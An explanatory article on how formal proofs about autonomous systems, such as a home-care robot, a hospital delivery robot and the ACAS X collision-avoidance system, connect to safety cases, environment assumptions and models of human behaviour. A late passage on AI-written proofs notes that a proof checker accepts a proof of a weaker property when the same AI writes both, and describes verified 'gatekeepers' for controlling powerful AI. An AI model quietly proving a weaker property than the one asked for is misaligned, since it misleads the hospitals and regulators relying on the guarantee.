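# Safety arguments that connect formal verification of autonomous systems to the social settings where they are used

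## What are a safety case, a formal verification and a social context?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions without direct human control of each one. Examples include driverless cars, robots that inspect nuclear plants and robots that help people at home. Engineers have two different ways of arguing that such a system is fit to use. Formal verification is mathematical proof, or exhaustive checking by a tool, that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A proof is exact but covers little, while a safety case also has to cover matters such as who is in the room, who answers the alarm and what the law allows, most of which have no obvious mathematical form. Anyone who bases a safety case partly on a proof has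 to work out how the two connect.

### A robot in the kitchen

ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a research project on a home-care robot. According to the University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)*, it aims to help people with mild cognitive and motor impairments keep living in their own homes. The robot is a TIAGo, made by PAL Robotics, and has a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, one arm, and a head with a camera. According to the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, the robot is between 110 and 140 centimetres tall, can lift 3 kilograms and moves at up to one metre per second, a slow walking pace.

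The robot has two jobs. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) report in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, a dementia-care provider, helped define them. One is to help the user cook a simple pasta dish by talking them through the steps, fetching some of the ingredients and utensils, and reminding them where to find the things it cannot reach. The other is to call emergency support if there is a fire or if it detects the user lying on the floor. Everyday events can interrupt both jobs. For example, the phone may ring halfway through a recipe, or the user may accidentally switch off the light, leaving the camera unable to detect anything. The robot is a prototype that the researchers tested in a home-like setting.

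### Safety cases

The definition says "acceptably" because a safety case allows for some remaining risk. In British practice, a company must show that it has reduced the risks as low as is reasonably practicable. "Reasonably" allows the company to consider cost, but the greater the risk, the more it must spend on controlling it. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), an account by an official who worked on offshore safety, places this approach in a longer British tradition of rules that set a goal and leave the means open. The Factories Act 1961, for example, required only that dangerous parts of machinery be "securely fenced", and left the factory to decide which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. The Power Press Regulations 1965, by contrast, prohibited anyone from using a press after resetting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A regulator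 who asks for a safety case also lets the company choose the means, but expects it to argue that they are good enough.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, though the date depends on what one counts. In 1957 one of the plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. After an inquiry, Parliament passed the first Nuclear Installations Act in 1959, which set up a licensing system, according to the website History of Occupational Safety and Health. A nuclear inspectorate followed, but its powers did not at first extend to Windscale, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first adoption of safety cases to 1965, the year of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which merged two earlier Acts. The duty to produce a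 safety case is in a standard condition of the licence that every plant must hold, rather than in the Act itself.

Other industries followed, often after fatal accidents. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, recount that the first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues connect rail safety cases with the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. But the *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force about six years after Clapham, and Johnson, in *Safety Cases*, ties the new arrangements to the restructuring that followed privatisation, when the companies running the track and the trains each had to produce a safety case. Both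 explanations are probably right, since Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six industries and found that accidents and economic or organisational upheaval had both pushed them towards safety cases.

These early safety cases looked different from the ones engineers draw today. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s but place its conceptual basis in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. Their point was that test reports do not form an argument until somebody writes down which claim each report supports and why.

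### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at York, is a diagram language for doing that. It has six main elements, and Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, illustrate them with a generic control system. An invented argument for the care robot, on the same pattern, needs only five nodes:

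| Node | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The robot is acceptably safe to help one person cook at home. |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each identified hazard in turn. |
| A1 | Assumption | The team has identified all the hazards. |
| G2 | Goal | If the person falls, the robot calls for help in time. |
| Sn1 | Solution | The result of a formal check on a model of the control software. |

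A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. S1 divides G1 by hazard, and G2 covers falls. A full argument would also have goals for burns, collisions and other hazards. A solution is the evidence that supports the claim at the end of a branch. An assumption is something the argument needs but does not establish. If the team has overlooked a hazard, G1 can be false even though every node below it is sound.

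The table leaves out two elements, contexts and justifications. A context specifies how to read a claim. One attached to G1 would describe the kind of home and the kind of user the team has in mind. A justification gives the reason for a choice. One attached to G2 would explain why, say, four minutes counts as "in time". The team can't settle that by examining the software, because it depends on what happens to a person who lies on a kitchen floor for four minutes and on how long the ambulance takes.

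GSN is a notation for assurance cases in general. These include safety cases, but an assurance case may instead argue for another property, such as security or ethical acceptability.

### Three kinds of formal verification

The proof enters the argument at Sn1, and it is usually about a model. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers cannot formally verify many complex systems directly, so they build a simplified description that keeps the features relevant to the requirement and verify that. A model of the robot's software might consist of states ("fetching ingredients", "calling for help") and the steps between them.

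Model checking examines every state that the model can reach. The tool begins at the starting state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. A suitable property, in plain language, is that *whenever the robot detects a person on the floor, and the person does not refuse help, it calls emergency support within four minutes.* If the property fails anywhere, the tool returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that broke it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for the ALMI robot in which the engineers had inadvertently let it put its current task first. In the counterexample, the robot is fetching ingredients when it detects the fall. It takes three ticks of the model's clock to abandon the errand and two more to place the call, one too many for the four-minute limit. A tester who never staged a fall at that moment might have missed the error,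 but the checker will find it if the model includes that moment.

Probabilistic model checking computes the chance of an outcome, from a model whose steps carry probabilities. Its property could be: *the robot gets the ingredients to the kitchen with a probability of at least 0.95.* Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes how the ALMI team represents a home as a graph, with places as points and possible paths as lines between them, each path having a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the long way round has two stretches with success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, while the short way has a single cluttered stretch at 0.90. If the stretches are independent, the long route succeeds with probability

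$$0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.97$$

and meets the requirement, whereas the short one does not.

Real models are harder because they mix chance with choice. The ALMI researchers use Markov decision processes, in which some steps happen at random and the robot chooses others. A checker can then compute the best or worst probability across all the robot's possible choices. Much of the randomness comes from people. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) applied the technique to estimate where the user would walk next, so that the robot could change its route on the way. The arithmetic is sound, but figures like 0.99 and 0.98 come from measurement or judgement, and any error in them affects the result.

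In theorem proving, the engineer states the property as a theorem, and a program called a proof assistant checks, and often finds, the logical steps that lead to it. A typical theorem is deadlock freedom, which means that the control software never reaches a point at which it can do nothing further. Yan and colleagues use the proof assistant Isabelle for this. Their method calculates a single condition that guarantees deadlock freedom for the whole model, and Isabelle's automatic tools can typically prove that the condition holds. Because the reasoning covers all values at once instead of visiting states one by one, the model can contain real numbers, such as a distance or a battery level, which would make a list of states endless. Deadlock freedom is a modest property, since even a robot that rolled back and forth between the table and the sink all day would have it.

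### Social context

Engineers already write down the conditions in which they design a system to operate. Carmakers call these conditions an operational design domain. In the automotive definition that Leahy and colleagues cite, they include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A list for the care robot might require a level floor, enough light for the camera, and doorways wider than its 54-centimetre base. Someone could check most of these in an afternoon with a tape measure and a light meter.

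The social context of a system is the people, organisations, working practices, laws and customs around it in use. It includes the user, who in this case may lose track of the recipe, not hear a question, or not want help. It also includes people who never chose to be near the robot, such as a visiting neighbour whom the camera records. Bystanders can have the most at stake. Elaine Herzberg was a pedestrian when an Uber self-driving car struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

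Operators are the people who supervise the system or respond when it asks for help, such as the care worker who takes the robot's emergency call. Their employer decides how many calls each worker handles and how to treat a worker who overrides the system. That treatment directly affects safety. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues note that staff who do not feel safe to disagree with an AI system's decisions are less able to oversee it, whatever their formal authority.

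The way people actually work also differs from the way the manual describes. Wilkinson wants the workforce involved in every safety case because workers know what happens in practice and why. Wilkinson also reports that it is not uncommon for inspectors to find an installation that doesn't match its safety case, and that some well-run sites submit poor ones. In the worst British example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fatal risk. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review, found that nobody at the aircraft's home base, neither operators nor engineers, had helped write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

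The rest of the social context is law and custom. European data-protection law and the EU's AI Act both bear on the ALMI robot, because the project intends it for use in the European Union. Custom is looser than law, but most people would expect a helper to ask before summoning a stranger to the house, and to act without waiting for an answer if the person is unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues write such expectations as rules for the robot.

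Physical conditions can be hard to separate from social context. A dark kitchen is a physical condition, and a robot's designers can specify what the robot should do without light. But the right response also depends on a social fact, whether the kitchen is dark because of a power cut or because the user has gone to bed and wants to be left alone. Leahy and colleagues argue that verification may need a wider notion of "environment" that includes ethical, legal and social factors. They warn that describing these factors may require very different techniques from those used for a physical space.

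Suppose the ALMI engineers correct the faulty design, and the model checker verifies that whenever the model registers a person on the floor who does not refuse help, a call goes out within four minutes. Then a woman slips beside her stove. The camera may not detect her behind the table. She may refuse help because she is embarrassed or confused, or because she has fallen before and knows she can get up. If the call does go out, the care worker on duty may be busy with another call or have no key to the flat. The model has no states for any of this, so the proof, though correct, does not yet show whether she will get help.

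## What does a proof about an autonomous system establish once the system is in use?

The check on the care robot's software covered whether a call goes out, but the woman on the kitchen floor needs somebody to come. In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a way to write down how what software does is connected to what people need from it. Their paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) is about software in general, not robots. Zave describes its message this way: for requirements, the environment is not the most important thing but the only thing.

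### Requirement, specification and environment

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out the scheme with three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. An environment assumption, E, is a statement about the world that should hold whatever the machine does. A specification, S, lays down how the machine must behave, and it may refer only to things that the machine and the world share, such as a sensor reading or a command to a motor. The engineers have succeeded when

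$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that R follows from E and S by logic, with no further facts about the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. The passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only read a sensor at each floor and switch the motor on and off. Stopping level therefore also depends on two facts about the lift. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. So if the software switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If the machinery wears until the car travels 10 inches instead of 8, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip on the step.

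Software alone cannot meet some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot tell passengers apart, so no software specification can meet this requirement unless the customer changes the lift. A similar problem arises if a care robot must call for help only when the person would later be glad of it.

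E also has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from the world the engineers surveyed. Jackson singles out traffic patterns and human habits as very hard to predict. For example, nurses who learn that a robot always stops for them may no longer look before they step into the corridor.

### A robot on a hospital ward

Take a robot that delivers medicines on a ward, with invented figures. It moves at 1 m/s. When its sensor reports a person within 2 metres, the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The requirement is that it has stopped before anyone walking towards it reaches it. The time and distance it needs are

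$$0.2 + \frac{1}{2} = 0.7 \text{ s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 0.2 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.45 \text{ m}$$

The engineers assume that nobody approaches at more than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. A person moving at that speed covers 1.12 metres in 0.7 seconds. Together, the person and the robot cover 1.57 of the 2 metres, and a proof assistant can confirm that the robot always stops in time.

Then the hospital opens the ward to families. A child running at 3 m/s covers 2.1 metres in 0.7 seconds, which is more than the detection distance, even without counting the robot's own movement. The proof is still correct, but the ward no longer meets its assumptions.

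| Case | Time to stop | Robot travels | Person travels | Total | Is 2 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking | 0.70 s | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m | Yes |
| Child running | 0.70 s | 0.45 m | 2.10 m | 2.55 m | No |
| Adult walking, brakes at half strength | 1.20 s | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m | No |
| Child running, robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.45 s | 0.16 m | 1.35 m | 1.51 m | Yes |

The engineers can also calculate the fastest approach speed at which the robot still stops in time. With detection at 2 metres, this is (2 − 0.45) / 0.7, or about 2.2 m/s. A ward manager can act on that figure, for instance by halving the robot's speed during visiting hours. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) ask for statements of this kind in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of three American workshops. They want every assurance argument to make explicit what it does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive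 the guarantee is to a change of context.

### Four claims that a proof leaves to argument

Even if the calculations are correct, someone still has to argue that the model matches the robot as built, that the formal property captures the requirement, that the assumptions about the environment hold, and that the verification tools are sound.

If the ward robot's brakes have worn to half their strength, the model no longer matches the robot, which fails to stop in time even for an adult. Brake tests and maintenance records can show whether the brakes match the model, but the match is harder to show for the sensor. Leahy and colleagues, writing for a working group of the engineers' association IEEE, discuss the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. The rule covers how the vehicle perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it decides to do and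 how it carries out the decision, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. They may be able to verify one of them alone, but a claim about the whole vehicle has to join all three. In the ward robot's model, "person within 2 metres" is a single line, but whether the robot detects that person depends on how its image-recognition software classifies, for example, a patient in a wheelchair with a blanket over their head.

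A formal property can miss the requirement in ways that look trivial on paper. During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator registered whether the current was on in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and counts the mistake among the causes of the accident. Jackson proposes writing, beside each basic formal term, a rule for recognising what it stands for in the world. The ward robot's property also has a gap, because a child who runs into a robot that has already stopped can still get hurt.

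Broad requirements need to be broken down further. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers can't simply measure that in advance, because they would have to run an unverified vehicle on the road for a very long time. They have to derive requirements for the sensors, control system and other parts, then show that the parts together meet the original requirement.

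People have died because a system's assumptions about its environment were false. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, the computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds because the system had not registered that the aircraft was on the ground. A safety feature that prevents reverse thrust in flight, where it would be catastrophic, also held it back. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) reports that the aircraft overran the runway and crossed an earth bank, and that two people died. The inquiry found no errors in the braking software. The software had operated according to its specification (Jackson's S), but the assumptions about the environment (E) did not hold.

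Autonomy makes all this harder than it is for a lift, and Leahy and colleagues present the difficulties as grand challenges for the field. Besides the social context, they stress uncertainty, and above all the "unknown unknowns" that no designer anticipated and no model includes. Many autonomous systems also plan their actions as they go, using an internal model of themselves and their surroundings, so engineers have to verify that model as well as the program that uses it. When something unexpected happens, it may be unclear whether the robot has left its intended operating conditions or the model described those conditions wrongly. The working group would like a system to judge how far a change has weakened its verification, and perhaps to redo the verification. The group admits that someone would then have to verify the component that redoes it. The group also wants the argument to come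 in several versions, because a bystander and a certification agency need to know different things.

### Bugs in verified software

The most direct evidence on how these gaps matter in practice comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program coordinates several computers that hold copies of the same data. The proofs covered the programs' code, not just a simplified model, so the developers had already closed much of the gap between model and system. The researchers read the code, ran tests that duplicated network messages and interrupted disk operations, and found 16 bugs.

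Eleven bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the eleven could make a server crash or hang. Verdi, for example, erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. In another case, a function from the verified part of Verdi ran out of memory if one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it used.

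Two bugs were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification did not rule out executing the same request twice. The researchers changed seven lines of the program to turn off its protection against duplicates, and the altered version still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. A customer might consider it a bug if their bank used such a program and it paid the same bill twice.

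The other three were in the verification tools. The worst made IronFleet's build tool report success whenever the underlying prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something obviously false. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers agree with one another and the main object of the proofs. Of 555 known bugs they sampled from four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing totals, since the verified programs were research prototypes and the others were large products with many users. Still, verification seems to have worked where the developers applied it. The bugs were concentrated at the boundary of what had been verified, in components that are typically a few hundred lines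 long. The researchers built a set of tests for these components, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The ward robot interacts with much more outside its verified code than these three programs did. They had only operating systems, networks and disks around them, which engineers can reproduce on a test bench, yet their shim layers still failed in eleven ways to provide what the verified code relied on. The robot also has to deal with patients and visitors, whose behavior no documentation describes.

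### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to the world outside the machine. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The world model corresponds to E in the older scheme, and the safety specification to R. The proposal is new in its scale, because it calls for world models rich enough to predict whether an action will harm somebody. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write or learn many of these models, and they intend the method even for AI systems more intelligent than people.

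One argument for proof is that testing can't give enough confidence. If a driverless car covers a million miles safely, that is evidence about the same roads and the same traffic, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Part of the argument is a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

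The proposal allows for different degrees of rigour. The authors' scale for world models starts with having none, and a trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks a little above that. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can mix these, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of a human being that is both accurate and readable, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover them all.

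Their short sketch of a household robot shows how much work remains. The specification requires that no harm comes to humans, but the world model lists only the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the constraints on the robot. The sketch for driverless vehicles is fuller, with models of people, monitors that check the assumptions during driving, and a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions.

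Critics object mainly to the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk also argues that the AI system itself is hard to verify, since even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules engineers could not get accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

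Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, they reply, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that a proof shows to be safe for n steps is in fact safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

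Suppose a robot takes one step a second and ε is one in a thousand. After 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the guarantee has fallen to 0.37. If ε is one in a million, it is still 0.999. The formula is correct, but the guarantee depends heavily on ε, which for a hospital ward somebody has to estimate by watching the ward. The reply therefore shows that writing the assumptions down is worthwhile, but the critics are still right that this does not make them true. Whether a detailed world model is worth the effort probably varies from part to part, and the effort is easier to justify for brakes than for visitors.

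Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) first directed by Dalrymple, has been a large practical trial of the proposal. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the task because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Nora Ammann, reports that £18 million has moved to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity,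 and the appendix lists robots in human environments among many possible uses.

### Proofs written by AI

The progress that changed ARIA's plans has also made formal proofs easier to produce. They used to require scarce specialists, and the effort rose steeply with the size of the system. By 2026, AI systems were writing long proofs that a computer can check. Engineers do not have to trust the AI, because a small, separate program called the kernel checks every step.

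This helps most with the match between model and system. Engineers can aim to verify the code that runs on the robot instead of a simplified model of it, and to repeat the proof after every update. They can also extend the proof to the verification tools and to the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. An AI system can also search for the weakest assumption that still makes a theorem true. The 2.2 m/s calculated for the ward robot is an assumption of this kind.

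The gain is smaller if the proof covers only the design. *Antithesis' Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, an article by a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in programs that follow Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft's core has a formal specification, but the people or language models that turn it into working code can make wrong assumptions.

A proof can't establish how fast a hospital's visitors run, because that is a fact about the ward that the proof has to assume. If a prover is told that nobody approaches at more than 1.6 m/s, it will produce the same theorem for a geriatric ward and a children's ward, whether or not the assumption is true there. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because in standard logic anything follows from them. Suppose one engineer writes that the sensor detects everybody within 2 metres, and another records that it sometimes misses a patient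 behind a bed curtain a metre away. From those two statements a prover can derive that the robot is safe at any speed, and the proof checker will accept every step. The checker will also accept a proof of a weaker property than the one the hospital wanted, which matters if the same AI system writes both the property and the proof.

Ammann expects that as proof scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. A hospital or regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system it is about to use, not another version. AI can help with the audit, for example by listing unwritten assumptions or estimating walking speeds from video of the ward. But those estimates are observations and can go out of date, since a month of video from before the hospital let families in would show no running children.

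## How can the behaviour of people be represented in a formal model?

A proof about a hospital robot depends on assumptions about how staff and visitors behave, and engineers can choose how strong those assumptions are. They can let the people in the model do anything, limit what they do, assign probabilities to their actions, or describe how a person carries out a task. Weaker assumptions make the proof cover more situations, but if they are too weak, engineers may be unable to prove anything useful about the robot.

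### Four kinds of human model

The most cautious choice is to treat a person as unconstrained input. The person in the model can take any listed action at any moment, and the model checker tries every sequence. For a robot that delivers medicines on a ward, the check might show that no combination of button presses can make it drive off with its drawer open. The engineers don't need evidence about how nurses behave, but they do need good reason to think their list includes every possible action, even odd ones such as pressing two buttons at once. They can't prove anything that relies on a person's help, because the nurse in the model may ignore every alarm.

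A model of bounded behaviour adds limits on what people can do, such as a maximum walking speed of 1.6 m/s or at most two minutes for a nurse to answer an alarm. People can do anything within these limits, so the proof covers unlikely behaviour as well as typical behaviour. The safety argument has to show that people stay within the limits, and measurements of typical behaviour are weak evidence about the extremes.

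A model that uses probabilities might include a nurse who answers an alarm within two minutes 95% of the time. A probabilistic model checker can then compute how often harm would occur if that figure is right, though it can no longer rule harm out. To estimate the figure, engineers need many observations from comparable situations. If nurses miss five alarms out of a hundred, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

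A task model sets out the steps a person takes towards a goal, and which steps they might skip or swap. A cognitive model also covers what the person notices, remembers and wants. Cash machines are the usual example. People come for money, and once they have it they tend to walk off without their card, which psychologists call a post-completion error. If the model includes this tendency, a checker will find that users can forget their card when the machine pays out first, and that returning the card first prevents this. Modelling a user who can do anything would not help in choosing between the two designs, because that user might leave the card behind in either. The evidence for such models comes from watching people work and from psychology experiments. The checker finds only the kinds of error that the modellers have included.

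### The pilot in the ACAS X proof

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn. The pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when ACAS X advisories are safe. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

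ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that its designers computed in advance. The table was too large to verify directly, so the researchers described, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will stay clear of the other aircraft. They proved this description correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They then compared these safe regions with the table's advice at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory, which took a cluster of computers about eight days.

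This model limits how the pilot can behave. The pilot begins to comply within five seconds, then accelerates upwards or downwards at no less than a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. If ACAS X strengthens an earlier advisory, the limits are three seconds and a third of *g*. Before complying, the pilot may manoeuvre in any way up to a maximum acceleration, and afterwards may climb or descend faster than the advisory requires. One proof therefore covers pilots who respond at different speeds and with different force.

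This freedom makes safety harder to prove. The maximum acceleration is usually half of *g*, so a pilot in level flight could push the nose down for the full five seconds, lose 200 feet and be descending at 4,800 feet per minute before starting to climb. Jeannin and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic, and they repeated the comparison with different assumptions about the pilot. In one set of about 196 billion states, they could not prove any available advisory safe in 10.4 billion, even if the pilot reacted instantly. With a five-second delay and acceleration of up to half of *g* in the wrong direction, the number rose to 13.5 billion. Some of these states may be safe anyway, because the proven conditions are stricter than necessary.

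The comparison also turned up bad advice in the version they examined. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another aircraft is 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, and is descending at 25 feet per second. They are approaching each other at 200 feet per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. If neither pilot changes anything, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, and they pass 560 feet apart. But ACAS X advises the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot complies at once, at a quarter of *g* (about 8.05 ft/s²), the vertical distance when they meet is only

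$$600 - (20 \times 25) - \frac{33^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 32 \text{ feet}$$

A pilot who ignores ACAS X's advice is safer than one who follows it, unless the system changes that advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same system behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

In about 15 billion states, the advice failed the proven conditions although a safe alternative existed. The designers regarded many of these as false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it later if necessary. The researchers therefore extended the proof to advisories that are either safe or still correctable. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. But under the extended proof, the pilot may have to obey a second instruction only a second or two after starting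 to obey the first.

The model also assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, which is in effect an assumption about its pilot. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead treats the encounter as a game, because two pilots who see the situation differently can interfere with each other even when both mean well. Assumptions about people can also pass from one proof to the next. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the simplest ACAS X model, including its assumption that the pilot reacts instantly, to show how a safety theorem carries over to a rewritten system.

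### How often pilots follow the advice

The five-second delay and the quarter of *g* are also the standard assumptions for TCAS, so records of TCAS encounters give some idea of how realistic those assumptions are. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. For 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required.

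| Advisory | Followed at 8 s | Opposite at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Opposite at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Level off from a descent | 42% | 41% | 68% | 15% |
| Level off from a climb | 44% | 43% | 58% | 22% |
| All that they could assess | 38% | 34% | 55% | 17% |

In the remaining cases the response was too weak or excessive. The 12-second columns include only the advisories that lasted that long.

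Eight seconds is a harsh test. Suppose a pilot in level flight has to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. A pilot who behaves exactly as the standard assumptions allow gets there after

$$5 + \frac{25}{8.05} \approx 8.1 \text{ s}$$

and just fails. Many of the "opposite" responses were probably late rather than contrary, since their share halves by 12 seconds. Lateness is a poor explanation for the climb advisories, though. Even an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs only 11.2 seconds to reverse into a climb at the same rate, yet at 12 seconds pilots were flying only about a fifth of climb advisories correctly. The radar data updates every four seconds, so the timings are rough.

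American compliance figures are higher, partly because the test is easier. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) count a pilot as complying if the aircraft reaches 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. They cite an earlier American estimate that pilots comply with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories.

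A pilot who doesn't comply with an advisory is not necessarily in danger. American crews may decline one if they can clearly see the other aircraft, or if they think the manoeuvre would be unsafe. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. But seeing the other aircraft can't fully explain non-compliance, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see each other. They did not investigate the reasons, but they found that aircraft whose pilots followed the advice passed each other at a greater vertical distance.

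The ACAS X theorem gives no guarantee when pilots do not comply in time. Pilots may comply with ACAS X more often than with TCAS because its designers tried to reduce unnecessary alerts, but this would have to be measured. The extended proof has the least empirical support because it relies on a second advisory. In the European data, pilots did not follow, or flew opposite to, more than half of the second advisories that strengthened or reversed the first, although there were only about 30 of these.

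Londner and Moss replace the fixed limits with a probability of response that depends on the encounter. They used 80,955 American encounters to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The candidate variables included the type of aircraft, its vertical speed and whether the advisory reversed its current motion. In simulations of dangerous encounters, they found that standard pilot models may underestimate the risk of collision. A model with a single average response rate will miss any tendency for pilots to respond least often in the most dangerous encounters.

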